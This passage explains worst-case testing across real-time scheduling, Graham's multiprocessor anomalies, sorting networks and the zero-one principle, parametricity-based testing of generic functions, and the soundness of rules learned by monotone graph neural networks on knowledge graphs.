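We can assume that the previous logging job has finished, because if any logging job is ever late, we can examine the first late one, and the job before it finished on time.

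The proof uses an order on arrival patterns in which one pattern is at least as hard as another if at least as much higher-priority work has arrived by every moment after s. A pattern that is at least as hard as another never gives a shorter response time. Many patterns can't be compared with each other, but simultaneous arrival with the tightest spacing is at least as hard as every pattern.

### Calculating the response time

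In the first R milliseconds after a critical instant, a task with period Tⱼ sends at most ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ jobs, where the brackets mean rounding up. The longest response time of a task with run time C is therefore the smallest R for which

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

where the sum covers all higher-priority tasks. R appears on both sides because a job that takes longer to finish suffers more interruptions. One can solve the equation by putting a guess into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. For the logging task, a good first guess is one job of each task, or 1 + 2 + 3 = 6:

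- R = 6 gives 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 7.
- R = 7 gives 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9.
- R = 9 gives 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10.
- R = 10 gives 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10.

The value settles at 10 ms, within the deadline of 12 ms, so no arrival pattern can make a logging job late. The same calculation gives 3 ms for the control task and 1 ms for the sensor task. Under gentler arrival patterns, the logging job finishes sooner. For example, if a sensor job arrives 1 ms after the logging job and a control job 3 ms after it, the logging job finishes after 7 ms.

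Yao and Zhang (2021) showed in *From Instantaneous Schedulability to Worst Case Schedulability* that other moments can be just as bad as the critical instant, so there can be more than one worst-case input. In this example, a sensor job that arrives half a millisecond after the other two also leads to a response time of 10 ms.

Liu and Layland also gave a quicker test, which only adds up the share of the processor's time that each task needs. If tasks with shorter periods have higher priority and each deadline equals the period, n tasks always meet their deadlines when the total share is at most n(2^(1/n) − 1). The bound is 78% for three tasks and approaches 69% as n grows. Chen notes that Liu and Layland's proof of this bound was incorrect and that others later repaired it. The three tasks above use 83% of the processor, so they fail the quick test even though they are safe. The response-time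 formula is more precise, but solving it is NP-hard in general.

The assumption that tasks are independent matters in practice. In 1997, a few days after the Pathfinder spacecraft landed on Mars, its computer began missing deadlines and resetting itself, losing data each time. *Scheduling Anomalies* (Hsu, 2011) explains that a low-priority weather task held a lock that a high-priority task needed, while medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from running and releasing it. The critical instant theorem ignores lower-priority tasks, so it cannot account for such delays. One remedy is to let a task that holds a lock temporarily inherit the priority of the task waiting for that lock. Engineers can then add a term B, the longest time that a lower-priority task can block the job, to the right-hand side of the formula.

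### Why a safe system must stay safe when its load falls

The run times in these calculations are upper limits, and most jobs finish sooner. *Sustainable Scheduling Analysis* (Baruah and Burns, 2006) introduced the term *sustainable* for a test if every system it approves still meets its deadlines when jobs run for less time, arrive later, become ready sooner after arriving or have later deadlines. These changes may happen while the system is running and may affect only some jobs.

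Sustainability had to be a separate requirement because some existing *exact* tests, which approve a system if and only if it would meet all its deadlines as specified, are not sustainable. Baruah and Burns give an example with two tasks that each need 1 unit of processor time every 2 units, and whose jobs must finish within 1 unit of arriving. The first task's jobs arrive at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the second's at 1, 3, 5 and so on. The two tasks take turns and never miss a deadline, so an exact test approves them. If the second task instead sends a job every 3 units, at times 1, 4, 7 and so on, the processor has less to do, but both tasks send a job at time 4, and one of those jobs must miss its deadline at time 5.

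A job that finishes early can also delay another job when tasks share a lock. Suppose jobs X, Y and Z have high, medium and low priority. X runs from time 0 to 4, Z arrives at time 2, and Y arrives at time 4 and starts immediately. If X finishes early, Z starts before Y arrives and takes the lock at time 3, which temporarily raises Z's priority above Y's, so Y has to wait. An exact test that assumes X always takes its full time would miss this delay. The response-time formula with the blocking term B always includes it and so remains sustainable.

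Upgrades make the requirement more important, because a faster processor shortens every job at once. Baruah and Burns report that real projects have failed or underperformed for this reason. In one control system, each output came a cycle later than the input it was based on, and the engineers had tuned the controller for that delay. After an upgrade, the output came in the same cycle, and control got worse because nobody had retuned the controller.

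Baruah and Burns recommend a sustainable test, even if it rejects some safe systems, over an exact test that is not sustainable. For example, they advise ignoring planned differences in start times and assuming that all tasks may start together. A test that assumes this would reject the two alternating tasks from the outset, because two jobs arriving together could not both finish within 1 unit.

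### Graham's anomalies

With several machines, even a simple and sensible scheduling rule can produce a longer schedule for an easier input. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied a rule that uses an ordered list of jobs. Whenever a machine is free, it takes the first unstarted job on the list whose prerequisites are complete and runs it without interruption. Graham credited P. Richards with first pointing out, in a 1960 report, that shortening jobs, removing prerequisites or adding machines could make the whole set finish later.

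A draft textbook from TU Dortmund (2019) works through a standard example with three machines and nine jobs, listed in numerical order. Job 1 takes 3 units of time, jobs 2 to 4 take 2 each, jobs 5 to 8 take 4 each, and job 9 takes 9. Job 9 must wait for job 1, and jobs 5 to 8 must wait for job 4.

The machines start with jobs 1, 2 and 3. At time 2, two machines become free. One takes job 4, and the other stands idle because nothing else is ready. At time 3, job 1 finishes and its machine takes job 9, the only job that is ready. Job 9 runs until time 12, while the other two machines complete jobs 5 to 8, also by time 12. Three changes that should make the work easier all make it take longer:

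| Change | Job 9 starts | All jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 |
| Every job is 1 unit shorter | 5 | 13 |
| There is a fourth machine | 6 | 15 |
| Jobs 5 to 8 need not wait for job 4 | 7 | 16 |

In the last case, the two machines that become free at time 2 take jobs 4 and 5. Job 6 starts at time 3, job 7 at time 4 and job 8 at time 6. Job 9, by far the longest, starts only at time 7 and runs until 16. The other two machines are idle from times 8 and 10.

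This happens because a free machine always starts the first available job. In the original schedule, jobs 5 to 8 were not yet ready at time 3, so job 9, the long one, could start. Each change makes jobs 5 to 8 ready sooner, so they occupy the machines first and job 9 has to wait. On a single processor with fixed priorities and independent tasks, a shorter job leaves less work ahead of the others, and a higher-priority job can always interrupt a lower-priority one. Under Graham's rule, the easier input changes the order in which jobs start, and a job that has started must run to completion.

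A better scheduler would avoid the problem. With four machines, it could give the machine that becomes free at time 3 to job 9 instead of job 8, and all the jobs would finish by time 12. The best possible schedule never gets longer when jobs shrink or prerequisites disappear, because the machines could follow the old timetable and stand idle in the gaps. Baruah and Burns apply this argument to a single processor that always runs the job with the earliest deadline, interrupting another job if necessary. If any schedule meets all the deadlines of a set of independent jobs, this rule does too. When jobs shrink, the old timetable still meets the deadlines, so the rule must also meet them, even if it runs the jobs in a different order.

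Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* points out that finding the best schedule for several machines usually requires a long search, whereas the greedy rule runs quickly. Hsu adds that a greedy rule may be the only practical option when the scheduler learns of a job only after its prerequisites are complete.

A single test still gives a weaker guarantee. Graham proved that going from n machines to n′, while also shortening jobs, removing prerequisites or reordering the list, can multiply the total time by at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′. If the number of machines stays the same, this limit is 2 − 1/n, which Garey and Graham (1975), in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*, describe as the best possible bound. For three machines the limit is 5/3, so given the run that took 12 units, no easier version on three machines can take more than 20.

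### Testing when sustainability fails

Even on one processor with fixed priorities and interruptions, whether the heaviest load is the worst case depends on what the engineers measure. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one task reads a sensor every 2 time units and another uses the latest reading every 6 units. When all jobs take their longest time, the system responds to any outside event within 8 units. But if a job of an unrelated third task finishes early, the second task starts too soon to use the reading taken at time 2. It uses that reading only in its next round, which can end as late as time 12, so an event just after time 0 can wait 12 units for a response, even though no job finishes later than before.

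One remedy is to make every job occupy its longest run time, even if it finishes early. The system then always behaves as it did in the test, but its average response is slow. Zhu, Ren and colleagues instead fix in advance which job reads data from which other job, using the run in which every job takes its longest time. They prove that this run gives the true maximum delay. In their experiments, average delays were 11% to 41% shorter than with the other anomaly-free method.

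Engineers can also restrict the scheduler's choices. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with several kinds of processor, where a simulation using the longest run times finished at 18 but a run with some shorter jobs finished at 20.5. Replacing each processor in the simulation with the slowest of its kind raised the finishing time only to 20. The paper's method partly fixes which processor each job may use and the order in which jobs start. Zhu, Gao and colleagues prove that progress is then monotone, so one simulation with the longest run times is again enough. The restrictions reduced the worst-case response time by an average of 5% to 25% across different test settings, but increased the average response time by 4.2%.

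If the scheduler can't be changed, engineers need to examine more than one run. *Revisiting the Schedule Graph Generation for the Exact and Sustainable Analysis* (2024) gives an example in which uninterruptible jobs meet every deadline when they all arrive as late as possible and run as long as possible, but miss a deadline at time 10 in another scenario. Its method is to build a graph of the schedules that can arise and check them all. However, the number of combinations of run times can grow too quickly for an exhaustive search.

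## How few inputs can test a sorting network or a generic function?

Graham's anomalies arise because job lengths affect which job a machine takes next. A *sorting network* avoids this kind of problem because it makes the same comparisons in the same order, whatever numbers it receives. A tester can therefore replace infinitely many lists of numbers with a finite set of lists of zeros and ones. *Generic functions*, which must treat data of every type alike, need even fewer tests, sometimes only one.

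### Comparator networks

A *comparator network* has one wire for each number in a list. Its *comparators* each join two wires, putting the smaller number on the upper wire and the larger on the lower one. A network that puts every possible list in order is a *sorting network*. *SAT encodings for sorting networks, single-exception sorting networks and ϵ-halvers* (Fonollosa, 2018) describes sorting networks as the usual choice for simple parallel sorting in hardware and on graphics processors.

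Parberry, in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification*, describes a network for four numbers that has five comparators and works in three steps:

1. Compare wire 1 with wire 2, and wire 3 with wire 4.
2. Compare wire 1 with wire 3, and wire 2 with wire 4. The smallest number is now on wire 1 and the largest on wire 4.
3. Compare wire 2 with wire 3.

Hinze and Martin follow the list [7, 1, 3, 4] through this kind of network in *Batcher's Odd-Even Merging Network Revealed*. It becomes [1, 7, 3, 4], then [1, 4, 3, 7], and finally [1, 3, 4, 7].

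Four different numbers can arrive in 24 orders, and ten can arrive in more than 3.6 million. The *zero-one principle*, which Hinze and Martin attribute to W. G. Bouricius, makes it unnecessary to test most of these orders. If a comparator network sorts every list of zeros and ones, it sorts every list.

### Why zeros and ones are enough

The proof in Har-Peled (2023), *Sorting Networks*, relies on monotone relabelling, which replaces every number x with h(x), where h is a monotone function. This may make different numbers equal, but it never reverses their order.

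1. If x ≤ y, a comparator puts x above y. After relabelling, h(x) ≤ h(y), so it puts h(x) above h(y). Relabelling before the comparator therefore has the same effect as relabelling after it.
2. This holds for each comparator in turn, so relabelling the network's input relabels its output in the same way.
3. Suppose the network fails on some list, so that a number b comes out above a smaller number a. Replace every number up to and including a with 0, and every larger number with 1. By step 2, a 1 now comes out above a 0, so the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

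For example, if we remove the last comparator from the network above, 7, 1, 3, 4 comes out as 1, 4, 3, 7, with 4 ahead of 3. If we replace numbers up to 3 with 0 and the others with 1, the input becomes 1001 and comes out as 0101, which is also unsorted. Testing the binary list 1001 therefore reveals the missing comparator.

Binary lists that are already in order need no test, because comparators leave them unchanged. There are n + 1 of these for n wires, one for each possible number of ones. This leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 tests, or 11 for four wires. The complete network passes all of them:

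| Test lists | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | 0001 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0100, 1000 | 0100 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | 0101 | 0101 | 0011 |
| 1100 | 1100 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 1011 | 0111 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1101, 1110 | 1101 | 0111 | 0111 |

The principle does not extend to ordinary sorting programs, which can use the result of one comparison to decide what to do next. A program could check whether a list contains three different values, return it unchanged if so, and sort it otherwise. It would sort every list of 0s and 1s correctly but fail on 3, 2, 1.

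Hinze and Martin point out that the proof also needs every two items to be comparable. They consider comparators that put the intersection of two sets on the upper wire and their union on the lower wire. Suppose we relabel the empty set as 0 and every other set as 1. If the inputs are {1} and {2}, relabelling after the comparator gives 0 on the upper wire because the intersection is empty, but relabelling before it gives 1 because both inputs become 1.

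### Why no binary test can be left out

For every unsorted binary list, there is a network that fails on that list and sorts all the others. Parberry calls such networks *single-exception sorting networks* and credits Moon-Jung Chung and Bala Ravikumar with an earlier construction. A tester who leaves out any of the 2ⁿ − n − 1 unsorted lists of length n would therefore approve some faulty network. None of these lists can be a hardest input, because sorting one never guarantees sorting another.

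For the list 1100, Parberry's construction gives a simple network that compares wires 1 and 2, sorts wires 2, 3 and 4, and then compares wires 1 and 2 again. The first comparison leaves 1100 unchanged, the sorting gives 1001, and the last comparison gives 0101, which is out of order.

The network sorts every other binary list. If either of the first two entries is 0, the first comparison puts a 0 on wire 1, and sorting the remaining wires then puts the whole list in order. If both are 1, the list contains at most one 0, since it isn't 1100. Sorting the remaining wires moves any 0 to wire 2, and the last comparison moves it to wire 1.

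This network needs only five comparators, as many as the correct one. On four different numbers, it fails only when the two largest come first, which happens in 4 of the 24 orders. Faults in larger networks can be much harder to find. With 20 wires, a network that sorts every input of zeros and ones except ten ones followed by ten zeros fails on 1 in 184,756 orders of 20 different numbers, so random testing would probably miss the fault.

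Such faulty networks are not necessarily faster than correct ones. Parberry conjectured that the fastest single-exception network takes as many steps as the fastest sorting network of the same size. Fonollosa found by computer search that this is true for four wires and for six to ten, but that with five wires the fastest single-exception network takes one step fewer.

Lists of different numbers can reduce the count, because each does the work of several binary lists. By step 2 of the proof, a network that sorts 4, 3, 2, 1 must also sort 1000, 1100 and 1110. For four wires, these five lists cover all 11 binary tests:

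- 2, 4, 1, 3
- 2, 3, 4, 1
- 4, 1, 2, 3
- 4, 2, 3, 1
- 4, 3, 2, 1

Four lists are not enough, because five of the 11 binary tests contain exactly two ones and each list of numbers covers at most one of those five. By the same argument, a network with 20 wires needs at least 184,755 tests, even with lists of numbers.

Inspecting the wiring doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Chung and Ravikumar used single-exception networks to show that verifying a sorting network is coNP-complete. It is quick to check that a network fails on a given list, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no such list exists. Parberry proved that the problem remains coNP-complete even for networks that take only about 4 log₂ n steps more than the fastest possible. The proof turns a logic puzzle with n variables into a network with 5n wires that fails only on lists that encode a solution. Verifying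 the network would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution.

A particular design can be proved correct without testing. Hinze and Martin prove that Kenneth Batcher's well-known 1960s network for merging two sorted lists works at every size. Their proof uses the fact that every comparator network is monotone, meaning that raising some of the inputs never lowers any output.

### Functions that must treat all data alike

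Programmers often write one function for many types of data. A function that reverses a list, for example, should work on lists of numbers, names or photographs. If the function is generic, or *parametrically polymorphic*, its code can move, copy or drop the list's elements but cannot examine them.

A generic function must work the same way for every type, which leaves few possible behaviours. *Logarithm and Program Testing* (Favonia, 2022) gives the example of a function that takes two items of the same type and returns an item of that type. It can only return the first or the second, so running it on (true, false) shows which. With n items there are n possible functions, and one test with n different values distinguishes them all.

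*Parametricity* is the requirement that generic code behave uniformly at every type. *Example-Based Reasoning about the Realizability of Polymorphic Programs* (2024) traces its mathematical form to John Reynolds in 1983, and credits Philip Wadler with showing in 1989 how to derive facts about a function from its type alone. For example, if a generic function f turns lists into lists, relabelling the elements before running f gives the same result as relabelling them afterwards. This holds for every relabelling, even from one type to another, whereas for comparator networks it holds only for monotone relabellings.

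In *Testing Polymorphic Properties* (2010), Bernardy, Jansson and Claessen used parametricity to decide which data to test. To compare a new version of reverse with a trusted one, programmers usually ran both on many random lists of whole numbers. Bernardy and colleagues showed that, for each length n, the single list [1, 2, …, n] is enough.

Any list [x₁, x₂, …, xₙ] is the list [1, 2, …, n] relabelled by the function h that replaces 1 with x₁, 2 with x₂, and so on. Parametricity implies that applying f to the relabelled list gives the same result as applying f to [1, 2, …, n] and then relabelling with h. Two such functions that agree on [1, 2, …, n] therefore agree on every list of length n. If f turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1], it must turn [Oslo, Rome, Cairo] into [Cairo, Rome, Oslo].

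The list [1, 2, …, n] plays the same role as the canonical instance of a query because its elements are all different and can be relabelled as anything. A list such as [1, 1, 1, 1] is a poor test because reversing it leaves it unchanged.

The result covers every type of data but only one list length at a time. Running both versions on one list of each length from 0 to 100 takes 101 tests and certifies that they agree on all lists of up to 100 elements. The new version could still differ from the old one on longer lists.

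### Testing with records instead of data

Some generic functions need only one test in total. One example takes a starting value x and an operation s that turns a value into another of the same type, and returns a value of that type. It can return only x, s(x), s(s(x)) and so on. Favonia suggests running it with 0 as the starting value and "add 1" as the operation, so the output is the number of times the function applied s. If the output is 3, the function always returns s(s(s(x))). With 5 as the starting value and doubling as the operation, it must return 40.

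In this test, each whole number is a record of one way to build a value from the available ingredients. A system that contains one record for each such way, and nothing else, is called an *initial algebra*. Given actual data and operations, there is exactly one way to turn all the records into values.

Bernardy and colleagues construct the tests in three steps, looking only at the function's type and not at its code:

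1. Separate the arguments from which the function can obtain elements from those that it can only use to examine elements.
2. Build the initial algebra for the arguments that supply elements.
3. Use its records as test data, and vary everything that remains, such as the length of a list and the arguments that examine elements.

The proof follows the one for reverse. Converting records into actual values is a relabelling, so by parametricity, running the function on records and then converting the result gives the same answer as running it on the actual data. Two functions that agree on all the records therefore agree on all data.

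The number of tests needed depends on the function. *Filter* takes a list and a yes-or-no check, and keeps the elements that pass. The tester can fix the list as [1, 2, …, n] but must try every possible check on its elements, which takes 2ⁿ tests for each length n. For a function that inserts an item into a sorted list of n distinct elements, n + 1 tests are enough, one for each place the item could go.

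Sometimes the operation on the records must satisfy a law. A *parallel-prefix* function takes a list x₁, x₂, x₃ and an operation ⊕, and returns x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃. It may group the operations in any way, because ⊕ must give the same result however they are grouped. Joining lists has this property, so Bernardy and colleagues use lists as the records and joining as the operation. The input [1], [2], [3] should then give [1], [1, 2], [1, 2, 3], and each length needs only one test. An earlier method by Janis Voigtländer used a type with only three values. Trying all combinations would take 113 × 3ⁿ tests for a list of length n, and even the number of relevant tests grows with the square of n.

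Records also make failures easier to understand. Bernardy and colleagues consider the false claim that filtering a list and then applying an operation f to each element gives the same result as applying f before filtering. A random test with numbers might report a failure on the list [3], with an f that always returns 1 and a check that only 1 passes. The test with records uses the list [X] and a check that f(X) passes but X does not. This shows directly that the order matters because f can change whether an element passes.

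Fitting a function's type into the form this method needs can take ingenuity. Hou and Wang (2022), in the paper behind Favonia's talk, replaced this step with a mechanical calculation for a broad class of functions. Favonia (the name Hou uses) had warned in 2019 slides that doing the step by hand was error-prone. For example, treating a list as a length and a rule that gives an element for every position is wrong when the element type has no values, because the empty list still exists but no such rule does. Hou and Wang's *Full Proofs for "Logarithm and Program Testing"* also shows that for some kinds of function no single type is enough, because a type with no values needs a separate test.

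### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee fails if the code can examine its data in a way that the method does not take into account.

- *Inspecting the type.* A version of reverse could check whether the elements are numbers, reverse the list if they are, and return it unchanged otherwise. It would pass every test on [1, 2, …, n].
- *Checking whether elements are equal.* A function could reverse a list only when all its elements are different. It would pass the same tests but fail on [1, 1, 2]. A check of whether two elements are the same object in memory causes the same problem.
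- *Side effects.* A function that counts its own calls could reverse the first thousand lists correctly and return the next one unchanged.
- *Computations that never finish.* Some languages compute an element only when something needs it. One version of reverse might simply move the elements, while another computes each element first. Both give the same result on [1, 2, …, n]. If computing one element would take forever, the first version still returns a list, but the second never finishes.

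Bernardy and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs rely on a strong form of parametricity, which holds only in a small formal language. They call applying the proofs to real languages only "morally correct", and assume that the functions under test have no side effects, use no infinite data and always finish.

Checks for equality are easier to accommodate. The tester treats the check as one of the function's arguments and varies its results. A true equality check requires one test for each pattern of equal elements, the same patterns needed for database queries with inequalities. Random whole numbers are a poor choice for covering these patterns because two of them are rarely equal.

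A compiler can enforce the main restriction before anyone runs a test, by checking that generic code never uses an operation that only some types support. Testing alone could not establish this, but once the compiler has, the tester can treat the function as a black box. In languages without this check, a tool can look for violations while the program runs. *Semantic-Type-Guided Bug Finding* (2024) describes a tool that passes in a placeholder value, which code can move but not examine, and checks that the same placeholder comes back. This can expose code that runs without errors but does not treat all types alike.

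The number of tests therefore depends on what the code can find out about the elements. For lists of four elements, the numbers are:

| What the code can do with the elements | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Move, copy or drop them | 1 |
| Pass them through comparators, with no access to the results of the comparisons | 11 binary lists, or 5 lists of different numbers |
| Check whether two are equal | 15 |
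| Check which of two is larger | 75 |
| Examine them directly | Every possible list |

The comparator row is about whether a network sorts, and the other rows are about whether a function agrees with a trusted version. The 15 tests are the possible patterns of equal elements, and the 75 are the possible rankings, including ties. A language model asked to reverse a list of words belongs in the last row because it has access to the words themselves, and renaming them may change its answer.

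A more general function can therefore be easier to test, even though it accepts more kinds of data. Favonia (2022) describes a program's lack of information about its input type as "its greatest strength" in a summary of the talk.

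## When does one small graph certify a rule learned by a neural network?

A compiler can check that a generic function never examines its data, but a neural network has no such code to check, because its behaviour comes from weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. For networks that work on graphs, a restriction on the weights makes the single test from database theory valid again. Researchers have measured what trained networks learn with and without this restriction.

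### Predicting missing facts

A *knowledge graph* is a database in which every fact either labels one object, as in Bank(Norda), or links a pair of objects, as in Owns(Acme, Norda). Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, so a common task is to predict missing facts from the known ones. In *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues give the example of a recommender system. If its known facts are that Dostoevsky wrote both *Crime and Punishment* and *The Idiot*, and that the user likes *Crime and Punishment*, the system might recommend *The Idiot*.

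A *graph neural network* makes such predictions by arithmetic. It starts by giving each object a list of numbers, with a 1 for every label the object has and a 0 for every label it lacks. It then updates the lists in several rounds, called layers. If v is an object's list before a layer, its list afterwards is

σ(b + A·v + Σ B·agg(neighbours' lists))

where A and B are tables of weights, with a separate B for each kind of link, and b is a list of constants. The function *agg* combines the neighbours' lists position by position, for example by taking the maximum or the sum. The *activation function* σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. After the last layer, the network predicts a label wherever the number in that label's position reaches a threshold.

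One could also recommend books with an explicit rule:

Author(x, y), Author(x, z), Likes(y) → Recommend(z)

A rule is *sound* for a network if, on every graph, the network predicts every fact that the rule derives. The network may also predict other facts. A false rule can be sound for a badly trained network, because soundness depends only on what the network predicts.

### A test on one small graph

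Suppose that no weight in A or B is negative, and that σ is monotone and never gives a negative number. The constants in b may still be negative. If the network combines neighbours by taking the maximum, one run decides whether a rule is sound:

1. Replace each variable in the rule with a different constant, so that its conditions become a small graph. For the book rule, this is {Author(a, b), Author(a, c), Likes(b)}.
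2. Run the network on this graph.
3. Check whether it predicts the rule's conclusion, here Recommend(c).

If it doesn't, the small graph is itself a counterexample, because the rule derives the conclusion there and the network fails to predict it.

If it does, take any graph G on which the rule derives a fact. The rule's conditions match some facts in G, and this match is a homomorphism h from the small graph to G. In every layer, the numbers at an object a in the small graph are no larger than the corresponding numbers at h(a) in G:

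- Before the first layer, every number is 0 or 1. Since h keeps every label, a 1 at a means a 1 at h(a).
- Suppose the claim holds before some layer. The object a then has numbers no larger than those of h(a). Each neighbour of a is mapped to a neighbour of h(a) with numbers at least as large, so the maximum over a's neighbours is no larger than the maximum over h(a)'s. An object without neighbours gets 0, the lowest possible value.
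- Multiplying by non-negative weights, adding the same constants and applying σ all preserve this comparison, so the claim also holds after the layer.

The number for the conclusion reached the threshold in the small graph, so it reaches the threshold in G too. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved this for networks that can also predict links. These networks predict links by giving a separate list of numbers to each pair of objects that occur together in a fact.

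The small graph is the canonical instance of the rule and, as in the test for query containment, the hardest case.

The proof also shows that a network that passes the test must recommend *Crime and Punishment* to a user who already likes it, because a homomorphism may merge the two books. A network with maximum aggregation and non-negative weights therefore cannot learn to recommend only *another* book by the same author.

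### Why sums need more tests

Many networks add up their neighbours' numbers instead of taking the maximum. Merging two neighbours then matters, because two terms in the sum become one. Consider the rule that a company owning two banks is a banking group:

Owns(x, y), Bank(y), Owns(x, z), Bank(z) → BankingGroup(x)

Suppose a one-layer network gives a company a point for each bank it owns and predicts "banking group" at 1.5 points or more. The rule has three variables, which can be merged in five ways. A company can hold its own shares, so x may be the same as y or z.

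| Merged variables | Small graph | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Owns(a, b), Bank(b), Owns(a, c), Bank(c) | 2 | 1 |
| x = y | Owns(a, a), Bank(a), Owns(a, c), Bank(c) | 2 | 1 |
| x = z | Owns(a, b), Bank(b), Owns(a, a), Bank(a) | 2 | 1 |
| y = z | Owns(a, b), Bank(b) | 1 | 1 |
| All three | Owns(a, a), Bank(a) | 1 | 1 |

A tester who ran only the first graph would see a score of 2 and wrongly approve the rule. The rule doesn't require y and z to be different banks, so it also applies to a company with one bank. The network gives that company 1 point and makes no prediction. Adding the condition y ≠ z excludes the last two graphs, and the network passes the test on the other three, so the corrected rule is sound. With the maximum, all five graphs get the same score, so testing the first one is enough at any threshold.

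Testing every way of merging is enough for any rule, because the resulting small graphs form the same covering set used to handle inequalities in database queries. If the rule applies in a graph, at least one of these small graphs maps into it, with different objects kept different. Each neighbour's contribution to a sum in the small graph then has its own counterpart, at least as large, in the graph it maps into, and any extra neighbours there cannot lower the sum.

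Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, proved that this test is correct. They also proved that for every network of this kind with a suitable activation function, such as ReLU, there is a finite set of rules that, applied once, derives exactly the same facts as the network on every graph. A finite set is enough, even though a sum can involve any number of neighbours and a rule has a fixed number of variables, because once an object has enough neighbours that contribute to a prediction, further ones can't change the outcome. In the banking example, two banks are enough. With maximum aggregation, the rules need no inequalities.

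A computer could find the complete set by testing every candidate rule up to a certain size, but there can be far too many to test. Suppose there are two labels and two kinds of link, and a rule's conditions reach at most two links away, with up to four branches at the first step and two at the second. The 2023 paper's upper bound then allows about 5 × 10²¹ sets of conditions. Listing every rule a network has learned may therefore be impossible, even though testing one short rule takes little computation.

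### How negative weights cancel a prediction

Ordinary training produces negative weights as well as positive ones. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied the R-GCN, a popular network for knowledge graphs, in a version that sums over neighbours. They found ways to tell from the weights which of its predictions still behave monotonically.

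Their method examines *channels*, which are the positions in the lists of numbers. Each channel in the last layer corresponds to one predicate, such as BankingGroup. A channel is *safe* if none of its incoming weights is negative and its weight on every unsafe channel in the previous layer is zero. Adding facts to the graph can then never lower the channel's value. For example, suppose the previous layer has four channels and only the third is unsafe. A channel with weights of 1, 0, 0 and 2 on those four is safe. With weights of 1, 0, 1 and 4, it would be unsafe because its weight on the third channel is not zero.

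This check is cautious, because two negative weights can cancel out. If new facts can only lower a channel, a negative weight on it makes a contribution that can only rise. Morris and colleagues therefore also track the direction in which each channel can move. An *increasing* channel never falls when facts are added, and a *stable* one never changes. Cancelling works for an object's own numbers but not for its neighbours', because a new neighbour adds a term to the sum, and a negative weight can make that term negative.

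The soundness test works for any predicate whose output channel is safe, increasing or stable, even if other parts of the network have negative weights. A network may therefore meet the conditions for one predicate but not another.

*Unbounded* channels are at the other extreme, and no rule can be sound for them. Suppose training also gave the banking network a weight of −0.1 for each dormant company that a company owns. A company with two banks and no dormant companies scores 2, but with six dormant companies it scores 1.4, and the prediction disappears. Even if a stricter rule required 100 different banks, 986 dormant companies would still bring the score down to 1.4. Adding dormant companies never makes the rule's conditions false, because rules of this kind can't require a fact to be absent.

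In a network with several layers, the penalty may have to travel along a chain of links. A channel is unbounded if some combination of labels at the start of such a chain has a negative effect at the end, counting only what passes from neighbour to neighbour. Once enough objects with those labels are attached to the start of the chain, each additional one lowers the final number by the same amount, so adding more eventually brings that number below the threshold. The proof assumes ReLU in every layer except possibly the last.

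An unbounded channel shows that no list of conditions, however long, guarantees the prediction on every graph. It does not show that the network makes mistakes on realistic graphs, because the number of extra objects needed to cause a mistake may be far larger than any real graph contains.

### What trained networks learned

It is easier to check whether networks learn sound rules when we know which rules generated the data. Morris and colleagues used LogInfer, a framework that adds the consequences of chosen rules to an existing knowledge graph. They applied it to WN18RR, which describes relations between English words, and FB15K-237, which contains general facts. For some datasets they used "hierarchy" rules of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y), and for others "symmetry" rules of the form R(x, y) → R(y, x). In the "superhier" datasets, a much larger share of the examples came from hierarchy rules,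 to make the rules as easy as possible to learn.

The networks had two layers, and the researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They compared the standard R-GCN with a version in which they set every negative weight to zero after each training step. They tried 1,000 random combinations of labels and kinds of link to look for unbounded channels. One suitable combination proves that a channel is unbounded, but a channel may still be unbounded if the search finds none.

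On all six datasets whose planted rules contained no negation, every output channel of the standard network was unbounded, so it had no sound rules at all. The results for accuracy on unseen examples were:

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, no negative weights | Planted rules sound, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN-sym | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
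| WN-superhier | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB-hier | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54.05% |
| FB-sym | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91.4% |
| FB-superhier | 98.87% | 99.67% | 51.9% |

This is the clearest measured case of a learned system meeting or failing the conditions for a worst-case test. On WN-superhier, the two networks are almost equally accurate. Testing a few small graphs certifies 98% of the planted rules on every possible graph for one network, but no test of this kind can succeed for the other, a difference that accuracy on a sample of examples doesn't reveal.

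The restriction did almost no harm here. The standard network fitted the training data more closely than the restricted one on all six datasets, but it was less accurate on unseen examples in five of them. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the restricted network's built-in tendency to learn rules of the planted kind.

A network that meets the conditions can still fail the test. On FB-superhier, the restricted network was 99.67% accurate, yet 48.1% of the planted rules failed the test on at least one small graph. For each failure, there is a specific graph on which the network misses a conclusion that the rule derives.

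In almost all cases, the output channels were either stable or increasing, in which case the test applied, or unbounded, in which case no rule was sound. The researchers could prove whether or not each planted rule without negation was sound.

### When the right answer is not monotone

Morris and colleagues also planted rules with negation, of the form

R(x, y), not S(y, z) → T(x, y)

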